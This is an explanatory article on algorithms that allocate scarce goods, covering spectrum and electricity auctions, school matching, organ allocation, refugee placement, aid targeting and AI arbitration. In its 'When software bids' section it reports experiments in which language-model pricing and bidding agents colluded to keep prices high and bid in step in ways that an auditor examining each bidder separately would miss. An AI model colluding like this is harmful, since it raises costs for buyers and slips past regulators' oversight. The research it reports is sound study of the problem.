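These simulations assumed that every station had a different owner, but in some markets investors had bought several. In the example above, an investor who owned the $3 million and $8 million stations could withdraw the more valuable one as soon as its offer fell below $10 million. That station would have stayed on air anyway, but the offer for the cheaper one would now freeze at almost $10 million instead of $8 million. The law keeps the bids secret, which limits what researchers can learn about how often owners did this.

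### How software chooses power plants

In daily electricity auctions, power plants offer to produce electricity for each hour of the next day, the grid operator forecasts demand, and software picks the cheapest combination of plants that can meet it. In simplified form, let c_i be plant i's offer price per megawatt-hour and q_i its output. The software chooses the outputs that minimise the sum of c_i × q_i while keeping total output equal to demand and every plant and power line within its capacity.

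*RTO in America*, a guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, gives an example with three power plants. Plant A can produce 600 megawatts at an offer price of $50 per megawatt-hour, B can produce 300 at $100, and C can produce 150 at $150. If demand is 500 megawatts, A runs alone and receives $50. At 825 megawatts, A and B run, and both receive $100. At 975, all three run and receive $150. Every plant that runs receives the offer price of the most expensive one needed, which rewards companies that build plants with cheaper power.

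Network limits can make prices differ by location. Suppose demand is 500 megawatts, with 200 in the town where C stands, and the only line into the town can carry 150. A can then supply only 450 megawatts, so C has to produce the other 50. The price is $150 in the town and $50 elsewhere. The price at each location also reflects the energy that power lines lose, as FERC explains. Europe's software, EUPHEMIA, maximises the combined gains of buyers and sellers plus the revenue from congested lines, according to ENTSO-E's *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?*.

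These auctions are not strategy-proof. When demand is 825 megawatts, A and C can supply only 750 between them, so the grid needs at least 75 from B. Suppose B's true cost is $100. If it asks $100, it makes no profit. If it asks $149, it still runs ahead of C and makes $49 × 225 = $11,025 an hour. If it asks $500, it supplies only those 75 megawatts but makes $400 × 75 = $30,000 an hour, and everyone's price rises to $500.

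Grid operators therefore need someone to watch the bidders. PJM's monitor is an independent company, Monitoring Analytics. PJM funds it, but PJM's board can't direct its work except on budgetary matters, and in 2019 the federal regulator, FERC, rejected PJM's attempt to limit the monitor's authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019). The monitor looks for manipulation and recommends rule changes, while FERC has the power to enforce the rules.

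Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) concludes that the energy market produced competitive results in 2025 because the owners of the plants that set the price generally offered electricity at about what it cost to produce. Yet the day-ahead market failed a test of competitive structure on 95.3 percent of days because the grid depended too heavily on a few suppliers.

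Where a congested line gives local plants this kind of power, PJM can replace their offers with cost-based ones. But the monitor has found that owners can still avoid this limit, and that no such rule covers the whole market when supply is tight. The monitor first recommended a stronger version of the local rule in 2024, and PJM has not adopted it, according to Monitoring Analytics.

### What people kept

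In both fields, people handed over the application of the rules but kept most of the other powers.

| Decision | Incentive auction | Electricity markets |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Congress and the FCC chose to move spectrum from television to mobile use | Regulators and operators chose lowest-cost supply within network limits |
| Eligibility | The FCC set the conditions for taking part | FERC approves companies to sell at market prices |
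| Price limits | The FCC set opening offers and revenue targets | Regulators approve caps on offers and prices |
| Intervention | The rules cancelled the auction if no target raised enough money | Operators adjust output every few minutes; FERC rules on complaints and rule changes |

A reserve price, the lowest that a seller will accept, is a similar limit in an ordinary sale. People can also automate part of setting limits while keeping control of the formula. Europe's maximum electricity price can rise after a price spike. In All NEMOs' *Explanatory note for the all-NEMOs amendments proposal* (2025), the power exchanges proposed counting a spike only if at least 5 megawatts had changed hands, so that a few small trades could not raise the limit for the whole continent. They consulted the public before submitting the change to the EU's energy regulators.

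Congress can also take back the FCC's power to hold spectrum auctions. It let that power lapse and later restored it. In June 2026 the FCC completed its first auction after a four-year gap, selling 200 licences for more than $3.5 billion (FCC, 2026).

### Can bidders trust the auctioneer?

Under strategy-proof rules, bidders don't have to outguess one another, but the auctioneer can still cheat them. Ana bid 10 and should pay Ben's bid of 7. A dishonest auctioneer could charge her 9 and claim that somebody else bid 9. Ana sees only her own bid and her bill, so she can't tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls this a safe deviation, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. The paper cites a report that online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

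Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when breaking them would go undetected by bidders. They study auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays, assuming at first that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. No such auction can be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once.

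A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is sealed-bid and credible. The auctioneer can't lie to Ana about her own bid, but she now has to guess how far below 10 she can safely bid. An ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible. Suppose Ben drops out at 7 and the auctioneer invents a rival to push the price to 9. The auctioneer doesn't know that Ana would pay up to 10, and if Ana drops out at 8, there is no sale. With the right reserve price, the risk of losing the sale outweighs the expected gain from inventing a rival.

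The same logic offers some protection in the incentive auction, where the FCC was the buyer. If the FCC had kept lowering its offer to a station after the solver could no longer find a channel for it, the station might have left the auction, and the FCC would have had no channel to give it. The FCC also published its solver and the list of constraints, so outsiders could test them. Published code helps bidders only if they can confirm that the auctioneer is running it.

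*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction stops being credible if only the seller knows what the item costs her, whereas an ascending auction can still work. It also finds that a first-price auction may be vulnerable to a secret deal between the auctioneer and one of the bidders, even when the auctioneer makes public announcements.

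### Whose money counts

A bid measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. A household that needs electricity for a medical device may bid less than a company that wants to run more computers. EUPHEMIA's objective adds up gains in euros, so a euro counts the same whoever receives it. Counting euros equally is a choice of weights, as is deciding how much each person's walking counts when a council places parking bays.

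PJM's capacity auctions pay power plants to be available in future years. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, calculates that existing and expected demand from data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions, and other customers have to pay much of it. After the governor of Pennsylvania complained about the maximum price, PJM agreed to lower it for two of the auctions. Without the lower limit, the second of these would have cost $26.3 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The lower price did not create any new power plants, and that auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability. The monitor argues that public regulators should decide whether to connect large data centres to a grid without enough capacity.

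Of the 84 megahertz of spectrum that the incentive auction cleared, 14 went to wireless microphones and to devices that anyone can use without a licence, rather than to the highest bidders. Societies usually rule out prices altogether for organs and school places.

### When software bids

The proof that honest bidding is best covers a single auction. Power companies bid against each other every day, and sellers who compete repeatedly can learn to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 18 today, but a price war would follow and both would earn 4 a day from then on. Let d be how much a seller values tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4d/(1 − d). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if d is at least 8/14, or about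 0.57.

Language models can charge high prices without being told to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models set prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination. The models' written plans included concerns about price wars. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far they colluded, so a company could cause collusion unintentionally. A competition authority would find no agreement between the companies.

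*Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that using different models does not reliably disrupt collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also finds that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collude, and that sellers colluded much more when they could message one another. These were simulated markets without a monitor or a regulator, so they show what the models can do rather than how often collusion happens in real markets.

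Some coordination is hard to detect from prices. Suppose two buyers in a first-price auction each bid 6 half the time and 10 half the time. If they choose independently, the seller receives 6 only a quarter of the time, when both bid low, and averages 9. If they always choose the same bid, the seller averages 8, though each buyer's own record looks the same in both cases.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) tested whether AI agents bid in step, using 60 agents made by giving each of 20 models three sets of instructions. Pairs built on the same model tended to do so, even after controlling for the features of each order that an auditor would see, while pairs built on different models did not. Bidding in step does not prove collusion, but an auditor who examines each bidder's prices separately would miss the pattern. Adding more randomness to the models' outputs weakened the pattern,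 and a regulator could require that.

Software can also design the auction. A designer can train a neural network to choose the winners and prices that bring in the most revenue, penalizing it whenever a bidder could have gained by lying. The most a bidder could gain by lying is called regret, and an auction is strategy-proof only if regret is zero for every possible set of values. But training usually reduces average regret over a sample. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 cases could mean no regret in 999 and a regret of 10 in the last. A bidder who found that case could exploit it, so the auction would not guarantee that honest bidding is best.

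A proof that honest bidding is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a language model will bid honestly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested language models in sealed second-price auctions and in auctions with a rising price, and varied how it explained the rules. One version described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. The way an auction presents its choices can affect how language models bid, much as it affects people. A buyer who already knows what a single item is worth to them doesn't need a language model, because a program that stays in until the price reaches that value bids as well as possible.

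## Can an algorithm decide who gets an organ, a school place or a home?

Organs and school places usually have no price, so they can't go to the highest bidder as they would in an auction. Somebody has to rank the claims before software can allocate the organs or places. The ranking may come from a list of priorities, a medical formula or a prediction of who would benefit. Most disputes about these systems are about the ranking rather than the procedure that applies it.

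### Matching pupils with schools

Many school systems assign places by deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley (1962) set out in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Each pupil ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order of pupils. Pupils apply to their first choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally holds those with the highest priority and refuses the rest, who apply to their next choice. It drops a pupil it was holding if someone with higher priority applies later, and places become final only when the refusals stop.

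Suppose three pupils apply to three schools with one seat each. Dina ranks the schools Lake, Hill, Mill. Eli and Femi both rank them Hill, Lake, Mill. Hill gives priority to pupils who live nearby, which puts Dina first, then Femi, then Eli. Lake puts Eli first, then Dina, then Femi. Mill accepts anyone.

| Round | Applications | Places held after the round | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dina to Lake; Eli and Femi to Hill | Dina at Lake, Femi at Hill | Eli |
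| 2 | Eli to Lake | Eli at Lake, Femi at Hill | Dina |
| 3 | Dina to Hill | Eli at Lake, Dina at Hill | Femi |
| 4 | Femi to Lake | Eli at Lake, Dina at Hill | Femi |
| 5 | Femi to Mill | Eli at Lake, Dina at Hill, Femi at Mill | Nobody |

The procedure guarantees that no pupil loses a seat to someone with lower priority, because a full school only replaces a pupil with one it ranks higher. Femi would prefer Hill or Lake, but Dina has higher priority at Hill and Eli has higher priority at Lake. Deferred acceptance also gives every pupil the best school they could get under any assignment with this guarantee. If pupils can list as many schools as they like, their best strategy is to rank them honestly, just as honest bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction.

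It does not guarantee that pupils get as much of what they want as possible. Dina and Eli would both be happier if they swapped. But Femi has a higher priority at Hill than Eli, so the swap would violate Femi's claim. An education authority has to decide whether to honour its priorities or satisfy more pupils.

The authority also has to choose the priorities. Suppose it decides that Hill should first admit children from poor families, and Femi is the only one of the three who qualifies. Hill's order becomes Femi, Dina, Eli. Femi now gets Hill, Eli still gets Lake, and Dina ends up at Mill. The change moves Femi from last choice to first and Dina from second choice to last, though the procedure and the pupils' wishes are the same.

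Organ authorities also make such changes. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Under the old rules, children ranked behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) describes pressure from doctors and families over children who were waiting five times longer than adults. The number of hearts has not changed, so some adults will wait longer.

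### Kidney exchange

People who need a kidney often have a relative willing to donate one but whose blood group or tissue doesn't match. Kidney exchange programmes look for groups of these patient and donor pairs in which the donors can give to one another's patients. Software represents each pair as a point and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, or cycle, is a set of possible transplants in which each donor gives one kidney and each patient receives one.

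Programmes usually limit cycles to two or three pairs. Surgeons normally carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor whose relative had already received a kidney could otherwise back out. Within this limit, an optimiser picks the cycles that produce the most transplants without using any pair twice. This problem is NP-hard when cycles of three are allowed, but programmes can solve the cases they meet in practice.

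Suppose pair 1 could swap kidneys with pair 2 or with pair 3. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one patient without a kidney. If the donor in pair 2 could also give to the patient in pair 3, all three patients could be treated, with donor 1 giving to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. Otherwise, counting transplants doesn't determine whether patient 2 or patient 3 should be left out.

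In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) based the tie-breaker on the public's judgments. They first asked people which facts about a patient should count. They then built eight profiles by combining age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission), and asked a second group to choose between pairs of profiles. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each profile. If one profile scores 1 and another 0.1, the model predicts that 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent, of choices between them will favour the first.

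The researchers used the scores only to choose between solutions with equal numbers of transplants, so the public's preferences could never reduce the total. In simulations, the order of the profiles changed which patients received kidneys, but the exact scores mattered little. The method also gave heavy drinkers lower priority because survey respondents thought they deserved less, and a hospital committee might reject that penalty if someone proposed it openly.

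### The UK's liver score

In March 2018 the UK began to offer donor livers to the patients who software predicted would gain most from them. Before then, livers went to regional centres, where doctors gave them to the patients they judged most in need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues write that they believe the UK scheme was the first to offer livers by predicted benefit.

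The scheme could have been based on need, utility or benefit, as the British Liver Trust explains. Suppose that, over the next five years, patient A would live 0.2 years without a transplant and 2.5 years with one. For B the figures are 1 and 4.3, and for C they are 3 and 4.7. If need decides, the liver goes to A, who has the least time left without it. If utility decides, it goes to C, who would live longest with it. The UK chose benefit, which means it goes to B, who would gain 3.3 years, compared with 2.3 for A and 1.7 for C.

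The Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. For each day of the next five years, it takes the patient's predicted chance of being alive with the donor's liver and subtracts the chance without a transplant. The score is the sum of these differences, which is the number of extra days of life the patient can expect in that period. The patient with the highest score on the national list gets the offer, and if that patient or their doctors decline, it passes to the patient with the next highest score.

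The five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, patients aged 60 and over could typically expect 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one. Patients aged 25 to 49 could expect 861 days without and 1,573 with. The gain is about 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. If a transplant would give a 35-year-old another 30 years and a 65-year-old another 12, the younger patient would gain far more life, but the score doesn't count any years after the fifth.

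The developers capped predicted survival at five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones. A patient group warned in 2015 that the cap would understate the gain for younger patients, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They also point out that most patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so predicted survival after surgery hardly affects the ranking. The score therefore mostly measures need, or how soon someone will die without a transplant, although the case for replacing the old system was that the new one would measure benefit.

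Some cancer patients fared badly for a different reason. The developers fitted separate models to patients with and without liver cancer, using different sources of data. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's record raised their predicted survival on the waiting list and so lowered their score. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. Each model's coefficients looked reasonable, and the fault appeared only when researchers ran comparable patients through both models.

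Patients had little means of finding such faults. Narayanan and colleagues recount the Financial Times's report on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, who discovered by accident that the score existed. Doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how it worked by entering her details in a web calculator that an independent surgeon had built.

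Early evidence suggests that the scheme saved lives, but the longer record is less clear. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11 percent before the scheme and between 6 and 12 percent in the years since. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any improvement came from a better measure of need or from replacing regional lists with a national one, either of which might have been possible with a simpler formula.

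NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. Earlier, in September 2019, it had mistakenly included an untested change in an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, which for eight days affected which liver patients appeared on the list.

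The age problem remained after these repairs. In April 2025, a group of patient charities called for the score to give more weight to years gained beyond the fifth and take some account of quality of life, and for the calculation to be published openly (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support helps people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in early or middle adulthood. The charities' statement also describes suffering that a score based only on survival does not count. Among people who had received liver transplants for various diseases, some had been unable to work while they waited, and one could hardly sleep.

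An official review then proposed replacing the benefit score with one based on need. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's September 2025 draft, the review recommended that the new score include quality of life and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a public calculator and an immediate right of appeal. The draft acknowledged that changes already agreed had not been implemented for more than five years. The review committee has since finished, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who exposed the cancer fault, would jointly lead work to implement its recommendations.

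Doctors still choose the recipients of many livers. The score covers livers from donors whose brains have died, while transplant centres allocate those from donors whose hearts have stopped. Livers allocated by centres made up slightly more than half of those offered over the first 90 months, but only about a quarter of those transplanted. PSC Support calls this local discretion a lifeline for some patients whom the score ranks low, and wants to keep it until a new scheme has proved fair.

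### Placing refugees where they may find work

Where a government first settles refugees affects their chances of work for years. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then choosing the placements that maximise total employment. In tests on data from past arrivals, the estimated gains in employment were about 40 percent in the United States and 70 percent in Switzerland.

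Such estimates assume that refugees would have done as well in their new locations as the model predicted. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested the idea much more rigorously in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each a person or family, into two groups. Software recommended one of the 26 cantons for each case. For half the cases, it chose the canton to maximise predicted employment, and for the other half, it picked at random from the cantons with room. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

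The groups had separate but identical quotas by canton and nationality, so the software could raise employment only by matching people to cantons better, not by sending everyone to the cantons with the strongest economies.

Over three years, adults in the control group were employed for 22.3 percent of the months. The software raised that share by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 4.33 points, which only just excludes zero. The gain was larger at 36 months, when 47.7 percent of control cases had an adult in work and the software had added 5.2 points. People who arrived after 2021 gained 3.9 points, but those who arrived in 2020 and 2021 gained almost nothing, probably because the pandemic had changed the labour market since the model's training data were collected.

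The realised gain was much smaller than the 2018 estimate for Switzerland, though the trial also imposed tighter limits. The authority gave the model no data on education, work experience or knowledge of the local language. Bansak and colleagues assume that the system costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and that each extra month of work is worth 1,950 francs to the government. At 0.7 extra months per adult, the system would still return about 27 francs for each franc spent, excluding development costs.

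The migration authority set the objective and the constraints itself. It chose to maximise months in work, averaged across the adults in a family. Another authority could have chosen wages, or given more weight to people with the poorest prospects. The Swiss procedure ignores refugees' preferences except on narrow grounds such as close family or health. Officers made the final decision on each case but followed 97 percent of the recommendations they saw, about half of which were drawn at random.

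### Finding the people in greatest need

In 2020, Togo's government needed to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used satellite images and survey data to identify the 100 poorest cantons. They also surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict those standards from records of calls, texts and mobile payments. The programme paid people in the 100 cantons if their predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day.

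The phone model missed 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the options the government had considered for choosing whole areas. If an area rule missed 60 of every 100 eligible people, for example, the phone model would miss between 47 and 58. The model missed 9 to 35 percent more people than the complete registers that the researchers simulated, but it was a good substitute because the country had no such register. It could not find poor people who had no phone, and anyone it missed because of their calling pattern would have struggled to prove the mistake.

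Aiken and colleagues later tested the payments in a randomised trial. Surveys showed that the cash had improved people's food security and mental health. Phone records could distinguish richer from poorer people at one moment, but a model using them failed to detect this improvement.

American cities have far fewer subsidised homes than homeless applicants, so they have to choose who gets one. Many adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asks about health, drug use, violence and similar risks. A single adult could score up to 17, and anyone who scored 8 or more was recommended for permanent housing with support. *Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) in real-world implementation* (Brown and colleagues, 2018) covered 1,495 people in a Midwestern county. It found that the same person could get quite different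 scores on different occasions, and that the scores did not significantly predict who would become homeless again. People also scored higher if they disclosed traumatic facts to a stranger. The tool's developer announced in late 2020 that it would phase the tool out.

That year, Allegheny County, which also scores families for the risk of child abuse, replaced most of the questions with a prediction. Its model uses county records to estimate the chance of each of three events within 12 months if a person stays homeless: going to jail, entering a psychiatric hospital, or making at least four emergency room visits. It combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 10. Applicants no longer have to recount their worst experiences, but someone who avoids hospitals or recently moved to the county will have fewer records and may look less vulnerable than they are.

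### When prediction is the wrong tool

The housing score predicts harm, but the county wants to know how much harm a home would prevent. One person may be very likely to return to hospital with or without a flat, while another with a lower score may recover completely once housed. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) treats this mismatch as a standard flaw in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures.

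Wang and colleagues identify six more flaws. The outcome a model predicts may differ from the one that matters, as with the five-year cap on the liver score. Conditions may change after training, as they did in Switzerland. Some outcomes are too uncertain for any model to predict well, and a model may be less accurate for some groups than for others. People may change their behaviour to improve their scores. Finally, those affected often have no effective way to challenge the decision. They argue that these flaws recur so often that developers should have to show they have dealt with them before anyone accepts a system as legitimate.

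Narayanan and colleagues accept that prediction may be justified for allocating livers, because doctors must choose quickly among many patients with good claims and medical outcomes are easier to predict than crime. They object mainly to how the scheme's values were set. Total years of life are easy to maximise by computer, whereas nobody wants to decide exactly how much past drinking should count against a patient. Officials can therefore end up with a utilitarian policy without a public decision to adopt one.

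Another objection is that money spent on a better algorithm could buy more homes instead. Suppose a city has 100 flats for 1,000 homeless adults, 200 of whom are in the greatest need. It uses a score to choose who gets a flat, and half of the people selected come from those 200, so it houses 50 of them. A better model that raised the share to 60 percent would house 10 more. Adding 25 flats would also house 10 more if 40 percent of the next people on the list were in the greatest need, along with 15 other people. Software costs less than flats, but each further gain in accuracy may be harder to get.

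*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) works out when a small improvement in prediction is worth more than a small expansion of the service. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Perdomo and two co-authors applied the question to long-term unemployment in Germany. They found that better prediction is most valuable when the existing model explains almost nothing or almost everything. Between those extremes, where most social predictions lie, expanding the service often does more good.

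A simple rule sometimes directs help as well as a predictive algorithm does. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argue that the state could have directed help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, since pupils at high risk were concentrated in the same places. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that waiting to gather more data can make allocation worse even as predictions improve, because people may suffer the predicted outcome in the meantime.

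Defenders of prediction reply, with good evidence, that caseworkers also ration by guesswork. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) draws on Ægisdóttir and colleagues' (2006) review of 56 years of research, which found that statistical methods were about 13 percent more accurate than mental health clinicians in the most rigorous studies. In Switzerland, the usual procedure for refugees without family ties was so close to a lottery that researchers could imitate it with random draws. The UK's older liver system already used a formula to measure how ill patients were. Rejecting a flawed model would leave these decisions to other methods, whose flaws may never have been measured.

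The reply works best where everyone agrees on the desired outcome and the alternative is close to chance, as with jobs for refugees. It is weaker for housing, where a caseworker's guess and a model's score may both estimate the wrong thing. It also doesn't rule out an open lottery. In the UK, a random draw assigns about 10 percent of liver offers on the ordinary list to patients with rarer conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time because it cannot score them like the others.

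### Who sets the weights?

If the weights are value judgements, the people affected could set them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and must decide which organisation receives each donation. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but poorer neighbourhoods may be further away.

At a food charity, donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own views on who should receive donations. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty, size and how recently they had received food, and software inferred the weight each person gave to these factors. Participants could also state their rules directly, then choose the model that represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system converted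 the ranks to points and recommended the organisations with the highest totals. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the resulting policy spread food more fairly than the charity's past decisions had.

This kind of participation partly resolves the value question by making the trade-offs visible and giving people who live with the results some control over them. But somebody still has to decide who takes part and how much each vote counts. The charity's staff received more weight than the recipients, and a different split could have sent the food elsewhere. Adding up opinions in a points system also leaves open whether some of them, such as hostility to a minority, should count at all.

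People's opinions about who should receive a kidney may not be stable. In *On the stability of moral preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put the same questions on this to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, respondents changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. People also disagree with one another, and averaging their views into a single set of weights hides this. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes drawing a new set of weights at random from the range of public views each time the software runs. Minority views would then sometimes prevail, but a patient's chance of getting a kidney would depend partly on which views were drawn for that run.

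Deliberation can give people time to hear objections and change their minds for good reasons. The United States redesigned its kidney allocation rules through a public process, which Narayanan and colleagues credit with exposing flaws the developers had missed and making the final system more legitimate. But the process took a decade, during which patients remained under a far worse system.

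## Can a machine settle a dispute or judge a case?

Unlike patients ranked for a liver transplant, the two sides in a dispute disagree with each other about what happened or what the law requires, and whoever decides has to hear both. Software now helps resolve disputes in online shops, private arbitration and national courts, and it generally has the largest role where people have agreed to use it.

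### Software that settles and software that guides

eBay's dispute system comes close to full automation. A buyer reports that a parcel never arrived or that the goods don't match their description. The software puts fixed questions to both sides, suggests the usual remedies, such as a refund or a return, and passes the case to an employee if they can't agree. Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, has put the volume at about 60 million disputes a year, with some 90 percent ending without an employee's involvement. Many of those end because the buyer and seller reach a deal, so the figure shows that software is good at arranging settlements. It says little about how well software would judge the cases that don't settle.

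British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, uses software mainly to guide people. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, among other disputes. An online questionnaire helps people work out their legal position and offers them template letters. If they go ahead with a claim, they can negotiate online and then get help from a human facilitator. A human tribunal member decides anything still unresolved.

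In one of the tribunal's best-known cases, a passenger complained that Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal member rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

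Although Estonia is often said to have gone much further, its Ministry of Justice stated in 2022 that there had never been a project to develop a "robot judge", or even an ambition to start one. The ministry was correcting a 2019 Wired report that the country was designing one for claims of up to €7,000. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps, such as orders to pay undisputed debts.

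### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree that a private arbitrator will settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the arbitrator's ruling, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has administered such cases since 1926, launched an AI arbitrator. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

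In the procedure described in *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the claimant files the case on an online platform and the respondent answers. The software extracts the claims, organises the submissions into a single account of the case, and proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review. It then writes a case summary and a draft award. A human arbitrator trained to use the system reviews the draft, revises or rejects it, and signs the final award. The parties can also correct the software's account of their case before the arbitrator evaluates it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*.

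Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

The AAA advertises savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports the AAA's projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a time saving of 40 to 50 percent. The two estimates of time saved don't match, and none of these figures came from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, four months after the launch. The consent rule may be part of the reason, since people already in a dispute may be wary of a new procedure that their opponent prefers.

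Nobody yet knows how courts will treat these awards. Under the New York Convention, the treaty that makes awards enforceable across borders, a losing party could argue that an award drafted by the software was not "made by arbitrators", or that enforcing it would violate public policy. Akin Gump thinks the human arbitrator's role reduces the risk that the first argument succeeds but may not remove it.

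Courts have already had to consider arbitrators who used AI on their own initiative. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked an American court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

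### Software in national courts

Chinese courts use software to find similar past cases, draft documents and warn judges when a planned ruling departs from the usual pattern. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told courts that AI must never replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops, and that judges may treat its output only as a reference. Judges still make the decision after a warning, but they have a reason to follow the usual pattern if they expect to have to explain a departure from it.

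Abu Dhabi announced a more ambitious plan in July 2026. *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026), a Russian news item, relays the state news agency's description of a platform for making judicial decisions under full human observation and review. The authorities call it the first of its kind in the world and plan to introduce it in stages over 18 months. They expect faster and more consistent rulings. How much the platform will decide depends on what it gives the human reviewers, such as a finished draft or a list of relevant laws.

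Elsewhere, courts are mostly adopting AI as an assistant. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, IBM is working with regional courts in Germany on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments, and the British government plans assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Courts.

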